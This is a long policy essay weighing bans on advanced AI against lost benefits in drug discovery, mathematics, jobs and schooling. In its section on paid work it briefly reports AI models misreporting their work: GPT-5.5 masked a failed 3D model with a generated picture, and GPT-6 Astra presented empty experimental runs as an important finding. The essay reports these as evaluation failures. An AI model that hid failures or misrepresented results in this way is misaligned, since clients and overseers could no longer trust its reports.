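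The 2025 statement would permit every update, and every successor until one came close to outperforming all humans at essentially all tasks. Aguirre would also permit successors, subject to his registration and approval rules, up to his cap of 10^27 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, which means a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. Since the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, they would reach his cap in late 2026 or 2027. After that, companies could make better models only by finding better methods.

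### The case that tools are enough

People who want to prohibit superintelligence generally say that society could still have the benefits of AI. The organisers of the 2025 statement want tools that solve specific problems, and Casar hopes for medical breakthroughs. ControlAI claims that its proposals would leave specialised uses untouched. The classification supports this claim for systems with narrow abilities, but not for every specialised use. The tutor that teaches fractions, for example, has a specialised use but depends on a general-purpose model.

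The argument assumes that many valuable problems can each be solved by a system built for that problem. There is good evidence for this in some fields. GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from 39 years of records. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) compared it with the best conventional forecasting system, which runs on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures, and one chip could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Like GraphCast, AlphaFold 2 does its job without being able to hold a conversation, and it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out in the laboratory.

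Specialised models suit weather forecasting and protein folding because scientists had already collected a large, clean set of examples for each, and there was an obvious way to score the answers. Many problems lack one or both. Nobody has thousands of solved examples of questions like why a treatment works in mice but not in people. To answer one, a researcher has to read papers from several fields, notice that two results don't fit together and think of an experiment.

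### The case for more capable general models

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the American bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He wanted safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside the development of better models, and warned that a ban would give China a strategic advantage.

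Castro was responding to the announcement, three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. His phrase "a sweeping ban on future advances" doesn't describe the bill very well, since developers could keep improving systems that are below the compute threshold and have no listed trait. It better describes what would happen to the leading general-purpose models.

Castro also contrasted benefits that are "already tangible" with dire risks that in many cases "remain speculative". But the benefits people enjoy now come from existing models, which a rule could leave running, as the treaty would. A ban on successors would give up the additional benefits of models that nobody has built yet, and those benefits are predictions, just as the risks are. His contrast is a much stronger argument against the ban on precursors in S. 5493, which would take existing models away.

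ITIF's statement doesn't compare general-purpose models with specialised ones either. To show that restricting general-purpose models would prevent many medical breakthroughs, it would have to explain why specialised models could not produce most of them.

The point about China affects who would benefit as much as whether anyone would. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies carried on, Chinese companies might earn the profits from a new medicine, but American patients could probably still buy it. American industry would therefore lose more than medicine would. Military uses of AI are different, because one country's gain can endanger another. Castro's further claim that stopping alone would do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks is too strong if American companies are ahead, because stopping the leaders would at least delay those risks.

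### A drug from specialised tools

Rentosertib is a useful test of what specialised AI can do in medicine. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Patients typically live three to five years after diagnosis.

Insilico Medicine, the company that developed it, used two sets of AI tools. One searched gene-activity data and published research for proteins that might drive the disease, and ranked a protein called TNIK highly. The other generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The company says it went from choosing the target to having a candidate drug in 18 months. Insilico started this work in about 2019, before ChatGPT and its competitors existed.

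Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the first evidence that the drug might work in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They gave 71 patients in China either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks and measured how much air they could breathe out. The average rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety, so these results are encouraging but not proof. Insilico announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) that the first patient had entered a much more demanding Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

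Rentosertib supports the signatories' argument, since specialised tools took a drug to its final stage of testing. It also suggests that faster AI would save less time than people may expect. If the drug reaches patients in 2030, development will have taken about 11 years, and AI did most of its work in the first 18 months. A superintelligence that designed the same molecule overnight would have saved at most those 18 months, or about 14% of the total, unless it also found a way to shorten the trials. Still, 18 months is a large part of the time a patient with this disease has left.

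Besides saving time, a better model could reduce the share of drugs that fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because they don't work well enough or have harmful side effects. A model that understood disease better could choose better targets, so fewer years would be wasted on drugs that fail. If the failure rate fell from 90% to 80%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines. General ability might help most here, because predicting what a drug will do in a human body draws on chemistry, genetics, physiology and the results of past trials. But no general model has yet been shown to noticeably reduce the failure rate, and it will take years of trials to find out whether one can.

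S. 5493 could also hinder specialised tools, because a program that designs drug molecules might have the weapons-design trait. The bill could therefore be worse for Insilico than the treaty, even though the treaty is much stricter about compute. The treaty would leave drug-discovery research legal, and the small models Insilico started with would fit easily within its limits.

### Mathematics

General-purpose models have a much better record in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a rough comparison with specialised systems. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini model read the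 problems in ordinary English, finished within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours a day and scored 35, enough for gold. The problems were different and the technology was a year newer, so generality doesn't explain the whole improvement.

In 2026, general models went far beyond competition problems. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension.

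Anthropic's models wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof known since the 1990s relies on hundreds of pages of difficult mathematics, and a team of people had expected to need years to translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents did the work under one researcher. Translating a proof into Lean takes mathematics, programming and the ability to read a paper and fill in what its author left out. A model trained to do all three has an advantage over one that can do only one.

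These cases are strong evidence against the claim that tools are always enough, but weaker evidence about the benefits of AI in general. Mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or trials. A model can try thousands of approaches in a day, and a computer can check the result at once. In drug development, by contrast, most of the delay comes after somebody has had the idea. General models may therefore advance quickly in mathematics and software but make a much smaller difference in medicine. Most of the new theorems also have no practical use so far, although some mathematics has become useful long after its discovery.

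Specialised and general systems also depend on each other. DeepMind used a Gemini model to translate about a million mathematical problems from ordinary language into formal versions, then trained AlphaProof, a specialised system, on them. In biology, general models run specialised programs as part of longer jobs, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that removed general-purpose models would make some specialised tools harder to build and others harder to use.

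### How much each rule would cost

The loss depends heavily on whether existing general models stay in use. Under the treaty, mathematicians and biologists could keep using the models that proved the theorems of 2026. They could run the models for longer on each problem, connect them to new tools and train new specialised systems on their output. Today's models can answer far more questions than anyone has asked them, so discoveries would continue for years after the last large training run. Discoveries would probably become rarer as researchers ran out of problems the models could solve.

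S. 5493 would harm science more at first, because its ban on precursors would probably remove the best models. A model that can prove a deep theorem can usually also write software, find flaws in software and help with AI research. A laboratory might instead train a model that worked only in Lean, but that model could not read the literature, and if making it good enough took 10^25 operations, the pause would also apply to it.

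Aguirre's scheme would preserve more of the benefits of general models, if people kept them from acting on their own. A general-purpose model that suggests an experiment and leaves a scientist to carry it out has two strong properties and could get a licence. That would suit a hospital laboratory, where somebody has to check each step anyway, but it would work poorly for the Fermat project, because dozens of agents working for 11 days can't stop to ask one researcher about every line.

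What would be given up depends as much on how long a restriction lasts as on what it covers. If governments lifted the prohibition in the 2025 statement after ten years, most of the discoveries it had held up would still be made. Under a treaty that lasted for decades, many patients could die before the cures arrived, and under the permanent ban in S. 5493, some cures might never arrive.

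## How much work would the permitted systems automate?

Most firms still use AI for far less than it can do, so they would keep finding work for existing models long after the last large training run. How much work AI would take over depends on how far models are allowed to improve. The MIRI treaty would roughly freeze them at the level of late 2026, a literal reading of the 2025 statement would let them improve until they came close to superintelligence, and having no restriction would set no limit. For the next few years, though, most workplaces would probably look much the same in all three cases. S. 5493, by contrast, would probably take away the leading models and so undo some automation that has already happened.

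### Tasks, jobs and adoption

A job consists of several tasks, and a firm can automate some of them without eliminating the job. Suppose ten bookkeepers spend 40% of their time typing in invoices, and the firm automates that task with software. Six bookkeepers could then do the remaining work. The firm might dismiss the other four, or wait for four to leave without replacing them. But if bookkeeping gets cheaper and customers order two-thirds more of it, the firm still needs all ten (6 × 5/3 = 10).

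Something like this happened to American bank tellers. The economist James Bessen found that the average city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, because cash machines had taken over part of their work. But this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40% more of them, and the total number of tellers stayed roughly steady. It fell later, when customers started banking on their phones and had much less reason to visit a branch.

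AI can also do more than firms use it for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, measured this gap in *Labor market impacts of AI*. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people were using Anthropic's Claude for only 33%. The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that sorts conversations with Claude by kind of work. The data leave out competing products, so the true gap is smaller. An earlier report in the series, from September 2025, looked at businesses that connect Claude to their own software. In 77% of that use, the business handed a task over to Claude instead of working through it with the model.

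### What AI can do on paid work

Three tests of AI on paid work have produced very different results:

| Test | What the AI has to do | Standard | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single assignments from 44 occupations | At least as good as an expert's work | About 74% of assignments |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | A reasonable client would accept the work | 15.8% of projects |
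| Epoch AI's tests | Tasks from a research group's own work | What the group expects of employees | 65% of requirements, but no task good enough |

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, gives AI models work assignments with instructions and any files a worker would need. Professionals then compare each answer with one by an expert in the same field. In the first results, which the trade publication CoinGeek reported, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model reached about 74%. That is impressive for office work, but an employer can't tell in advance which quarter of the assignments the AI will do worse than an expert.

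Later scores don't update that figure. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, an August 2026 newsletter item, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 1861 on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. This is an Elo rating, which ranks models against one another and doesn't measure how often they match a professional.

The Remote Labor Index is much harder. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the website Upwork. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. One project was to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it.

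When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all three and probably do better. None of Fable 5's work on the center's three example projects, including the ring, would have satisfied a client.

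Checking the work also takes skill. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 failed to build a proper 3D model and masked the failure with an attractive picture from an image generator. A reviewer would have to open the 3D model to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. A firm that relied on AI to check AI could therefore believe it had automated nearly three times as much work as it had.

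Failed attempts raise the cost of each usable result. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If a client paid that much for every attempt and 15.8% were usable, each usable result would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. Many attempts would cost less than the maximum, but the client would also have to pay for checking. At a success rate of 80%, a usable result would cost less than $190, and few freelancers could compete.

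Long projects were no harder for the models than short ones. They could produce digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. Many jobs probably include some short tasks that AI can't do, so a firm may need to keep the worker even after AI has taken over most of the worker's hours.

The index leaves out physical labour and any project that involves talking with the client, such as customer service or tutoring. Physical work is mostly harder to automate than the projects in the index, and routine customer service is probably easier. The 15.8% figure therefore does not estimate the share of all work that AI can do.

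None of the models Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work in November met the group's standard for employees. Slightly older models had also fallen short in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

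Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Both models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement.

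A similar pattern appeared in OSWorld 2.0, the test of how well AI can operate a computer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported in July that the best model fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, but scored 54.8% with partial credit. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, while GPT-6 Astra has since needed only about 40 minutes per task, so these systems are fast enough. Their problem is that one mistake can spoil the result even when they get most of a task right.

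### What has happened to employment

Economists have found that AI has had little effect on employment as a whole, but that there are fewer jobs for young people in occupations exposed to it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. In a revised version in November 2025, they put the fall at 16%.

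Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace what people learn from books more easily than what they learn from experience. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause.

But the timing casts some doubt on AI as the cause. The decline began around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and few firms had reorganised anything around it. Interest rates were rising quickly at the time, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of this effect, but a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners first.

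Other studies have found almost no effect on the labor market. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel and colleagues, 2025), from the Yale Budget Lab, found that the mix of occupations in the United States changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that part of the shift began before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on pay or hours. However, the Danish data end before agents were in wide use.

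These findings are compatible with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. People aged 22 to 25 make up roughly 8% of American workers. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 16% fall in that group's employment comes to about a quarter of 1% of all jobs (0.08 × 0.2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.0026). This would barely show in national figures, though it would matter a great deal to new graduates. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly found in 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically among exposed workers, but they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people.

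National figures from autumn 2026 are mixed. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). If firms were replacing large numbers of workers with AI and producing just as much, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. But pay and benefits made up only 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter (International Business Times, December 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). The share for the whole year is on course to fall below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

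Neither figure isolates AI's effect, because output per hour also rises and falls with the business cycle, and labour's share of income had been drifting down for years before ChatGPT. AI can also lower that share without replacing any workers. If a chip company earns an extra $10 billion in profit and its wage bill stays the same, the share falls. Gross income also includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, so the share falls when companies buy data-centre chips that go out of date within a few years.

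### A formula for the gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) proposed a simple way to estimate what AI adds to the economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labour and equipment. The tasks are weighted by their value, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's.

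Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments found that AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Since labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, their total cost would fall by about 15%. Productivity would therefore rise by 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%, over the decade. He then lowered this to a little over 0.5%, because the early experiments tested tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

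All three inputs now look low. The 20% came from ratings of what a language model could do with little extra software. In 2023, *GPTs are GPTs* estimated that the figure would rise to around half of all tasks once developers had built software around the models, and much of that software now exists. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where each workplace tends to need its own system, while a general-purpose model needs less adapting. The experiments behind the 27% used chatbots from 2022 and 2023 that helped a person write or answer customers. An agent that does most of the task and leaves a person to check it could save more.

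The table raises the inputs one at a time. Its last column shows the share of today's labour that the economy would no longer need to produce the same output, which is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the saving in labour on those tasks.

| Inputs | Tasks AI can help with | Share of those worth automating | Saving in labour costs | Gain in productivity over ten years | Labour no longer needed |
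|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| More tasks within reach | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| More of them worth automating | 50% | 50% | 27% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Larger savings as well | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.9% | 12.5% |

The last row is about ten times Acemoglu's result. It is a generous estimate for today's models, because nobody has measured a 50% saving across half of the tasks AI could do, and Epoch's tests suggest that people still have to fix a lot of AI's work. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out new products, new kinds of job and anything AI might contribute to science.

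Even the last row does not amount to mass unemployment. Spread over ten years, it means 1.25% less labour a year. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so employers as a group could make that cut by replacing only half of them. But the losses would be much larger in some occupations than in others, and young applicants would suffer first, because firms that don't replace retirees have fewer openings for beginners.

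### Forecasts and their assumptions

Official forecasts from early 2026 range from near the top of the table to slightly beyond its last row. In its February outlook, the US Congressional Budget Office expected generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 1% over a decade, assuming that firms would adopt AI gradually. The International Monetary Fund estimated in its January update that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, which would come to roughly 1% to 8% if that lasted a decade. The Fund thinks the figure depends on how quickly countries adopt AI and how well prepared they are.

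Neither forecast includes AI that outperforms people at most work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) covered that possibility by asking economists what they would expect if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, where AI overtakes people at most cognitive work by about 2030, they expected the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050, partly because the population is ageing. That would be a very large change, but far smaller and slower than the near-total replacement of human labour that some AI executives predict.

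None of these forecasts models a ban. The closest thing to an estimate of a ban's effect is the difference between the economists' answers for slow and rapid progress. It is imperfect because models still get better every year under slow progress, whereas general-purpose models would hardly improve at all under a freeze.

### Does adoption or capability set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the effects of AI more than the pace of progress in the models will. They call AI transformative, expect models to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But a hospital can't use a better model until it has changed its procedures, trained its staff and settled who is responsible for mistakes.

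Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories did not see the largest gains from electricity until the 1920s. Factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

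Kapoor and colleagues use the term "technological determinism" for the opposing view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle between an invention and its use. They attribute this view to many AI chief executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing model development. Kapoor and colleagues instead propose reducing the obstacles, for example by making drug testing faster.

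Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that people will invent new kinds of work and use AI themselves, but he is betting that AI is gaining economically useful abilities faster than people can find new advantages over it. He expects organisations with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy by outcompeting everyone else. Clark's company sells AI, so he has an interest in this being true, but his argument does show a weakness in the comparison with electricity. The slow reorganisation of existing firms matters less if new firms, which have nothing to reorganise, can start with agents in place of staff.

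New firms would still need customers who trust them, and in law, medicine and finance they would need licences that regulators give to people. They would also have to pay for the models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the effects of AI are spread very unevenly across the economy and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A cheaper model would do more to automate those tasks than a better one would.

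Acemoglu's formula shows how much this dispute matters. It calculates the share of tasks affected by multiplying the share AI can do by the share of those that firms choose to automate. Suppose that under a freeze AI can do 50% of tasks, and firms quickly automate 60% of those. AI then affects 30% of all tasks. If unrestricted progress lets AI do 90% of tasks, but firms adopt it slowly and automate only 20% of those, AI affects 18%. In this example, the speed of adoption matters more than the freeze.

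But the two figures aren't independent, because better models are easier to adopt. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch has now partly automated this step in its daily work. Doing so didn't require redesigning the organisation. If a model meets 65% of the requirements, a person has to find and fix its mistakes, but a model that meets all of them can take over the task. Small improvements near 100% can therefore have a large effect on adoption.

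Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about hospitals, courts and large companies, where permission and responsibility matter as much as the quality of the work. Clark's view fits freelance work better, because a client can replace a designer with an AI agent overnight without anyone else's agreement. The Remote Labor Index was designed to cover freelance work, so the rapid rise in its scores is a poor guide to how soon AI will change hospitals.

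### Comparing the three cases

| | Frozen models | Progress below a ban | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could still improve | Software around the models, narrow systems, and firms' skill in using both | All of that, plus general-purpose models short of superintelligence | Everything |
| Next few years | More automation of writing, coding, data analysis and customer service | The same, plus more complete projects | Much the same as with progress below a ban, unless superintelligence arrives |
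| Later | Automation levels off as adoption is completed | AI could take over most desk work | AI could take over nearly all work |

Results could improve even if the models stayed the same. The Center for AI Safety improved its agents' work by having a second agent criticise each project as a demanding client would, and send it back until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. This requires no training, so the treaty would allow it. Developers could also adapt existing models to particular jobs with small amounts of further training. Such methods would bring the work on some tasks up to an employer's standard. They would help less where a model lacks the judgement to notice its own mistakes, because the critic may lack it too.

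The middle column matters most for a restriction on superintelligence alone. An employer can replace an accountant with a system that does the accounts about as well and costs less, even if that system doesn't outperform all humans at essentially all tasks. An AGI could do this for almost every desk job, and the 2025 statement, read literally, would permit an AGI. People who support the statement mainly to protect their jobs may therefore get much less protection than they expect.

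### Would a halt prevent mass unemployment?

Scher and colleagues propose their treaty mainly to prevent human extinction, but they add that a halt would also be effective against other problems, including "mass AI-caused unemployment". The treaty is better suited to preventing such unemployment than the statement is, because it would stop developers before they reached an AGI that could automate AI research. If unemployment on that scale requires models much better than today's, the treaty would prevent it while it was in force. AI has so far had no clear effect on employment outside a few groups of workers, which suggests that better models would be required.

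A halt would also help by slowing automation. Automating 12.5% of labour, the figure in the last row of the formula's table, is manageable over ten years. Over three years, it would mean automating more than 4% a year, which is faster than retirements alone could absorb, so many people would have to change occupations mid-career at the same time.

The claim is weaker for the next few years. The treaty leaves existing models running, so it wouldn't protect a junior programmer or a call-centre worker whose employer is still learning to use them. The halt itself could even raise unemployment at first, if share prices fell sharply and companies cancelled their building plans. Axios reported in November 2026 that investment in AI had helped US growth reach an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and much of that money pays for data centers that companies would no longer need for training.

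A government worried only about jobs would also have more direct options. It could tax labour less, pay unemployed people more or subsidise the hiring of beginners, and it could drop any of these policies if the problem didn't appear. They could probably handle automation at the speed in the formula's table. They would work less well if AI became cheaper than people at nearly everything, because most households now live on wages. Unemployment is therefore a good supporting reason to stop short of AGI, but not a strong reason on its own to stop today.

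Others argue instead that most near-term automation would go ahead whatever governments did about superintelligence. This is largely right for tasks that current models already do to an employer's standard, because automating them doesn't require a new model. The gap that Massenkoff and McCrory measured leaves room for years of adoption in computing occupations alone, and GDPval suggests that the best models can do a good deal of routine office work in other fields.

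The argument is less convincing for work that AI nearly does well enough. On the published scores, about five in six freelance projects and all of Epoch's remaining tasks fall below the standard. Under a freeze, better software would bring some of them up to the standard, and people would keep doing the rest. How much near-term automation a freeze would prevent depends on how much such work there is, and neither test is representative enough of the economy to give a figure.

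If AI kept improving below the limit set by a ban, it could do much of that work, so a ban that applied only close to superintelligence would barely change the next few years. S. 5493 would change them a great deal, because a firm that had handed its programming or customer service to a leading model would have to use a weaker one or hire people again. Some former employees might welcome that, but customers would probably pay more, and the new jobs would last only until Congress changed the law or developers found a way to do the same work with a model that had none of the listed traits.

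## What would the permitted systems change in education?

Most proposals to ban superintelligence would not affect the AI tutors, writing aids and marking systems that schools now use, because these run largely on existing general-purpose models. S. 5493 is the exception, since it would probably remove the leading models.

Many students and teachers already use AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND found that 54% of American middle and high school students used it for school, as did 53% of teachers of English, maths and science. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) describes products that write lesson plans and score work for teachers, and others that tutor students directly. Their makers claim benefits confidently but offer limited evidence.

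Little of the research can show cause and effect. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reported that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for causal evidence. Most of the 52 are randomised trials, and most of the recent ones took place in universities rather than schools. The reviewers concluded that AI is more likely to help when it explains material, guides practice or comments on students' own work than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

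### Better homework, worse exams

AI can raise a student's marks while reducing what the student learns. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes. The second had GPT Base, which used GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. Each of the four 90-minute sessions had a lesson, then practice, then an exam that students took without help.

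During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, explains that most GPT Base students asked for the answer and copied it, although the answer was right only 51% of the time. They thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

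Models have improved greatly since then, and the leading ones now rarely get school maths wrong, so students are less likely to copy a mistake. They still skip just as much thinking when they copy a correct answer. Better models may make copying more tempting, because the homework will get a good mark. An agent that can operate a web browser could also complete a whole online assignment.

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) also found losses, with more recent chatbots. The study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, during which most of them started using AI. The Decoder lists Doubao and DeepSeek among the most popular tools. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their homework time fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Entrance exam scores fell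 by 18% for high school and 24% for college, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

These students chose whether to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Losing interest in school, for example, might have led a student both to start using a chatbot and to do worse in exams. But Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses occurred mainly among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it. Users who spent about as long on homework as students without AI lost little. One would expect this pattern if copying were the cause.

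Another study, described by Walker and colleagues, analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an American maths program. It compared text problems, which students could paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A general decline in maths teaching would not explain this, because it should have affected both kinds of problem.

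### When help replaces effort

An ordinary chatbot can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let only a randomly chosen group use AI, and gave that group ChatGPT accounts with GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without help. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, also without help. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second.

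Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model to explain how AI can both help and harm learning. A student divides effort between writing and research (reading and searching). Both build knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. An AI tutor makes research more productive because the student can ask about anything unclear. An AI that writes the essay removes a reason to work hard, since the student's own effort no longer improves the mark. The student does less research and writing, and so learns less. Whether AI helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

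To test this, they read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and compared each type of user with the students who had no AI. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of a class to ahead of about 60% of it.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI available | Unaided essay a week later | Unaided test a week later |
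|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to explain things | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| Mainly to write the essay | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI write for them handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, because the students chose how to use AI and the last row probably represents only about seven people. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that provide better evidence, in which researchers randomly steered some students towards using the same AI tool for learning. Later test scores rose in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations.

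Hiding the answer is not always best, though. In a trial with GPT-5 that Walker and colleagues include, American college students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better afterwards than students who first got encouragement and hints. These students were getting feedback on practice tasks, so they may already have done most of the thinking. Giving students the answer seems to be fine as long as they make an effort themselves.

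### AI tutors in classrooms

Some purpose-built tutors have produced large gains. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which Harvard undergraduates took one physics lesson in a well-run interactive class and another with an AI tutor made for the course. On a test immediately after each lesson, they had learned about twice as much from the AI. But Harvard students are unusually good at studying, and two lessons are weak evidence of what would happen over a whole year.

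A trial in Sierra Leone was closer to ordinary schooling. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their maths lessons, with pupils working in pairs towards goals the teacher had set. The trial had 1,423 pupils, including a comparison group that had standard lessons. Walker and colleagues report that scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations with AI. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. Google helped run the trial, so it had an interest in the result.

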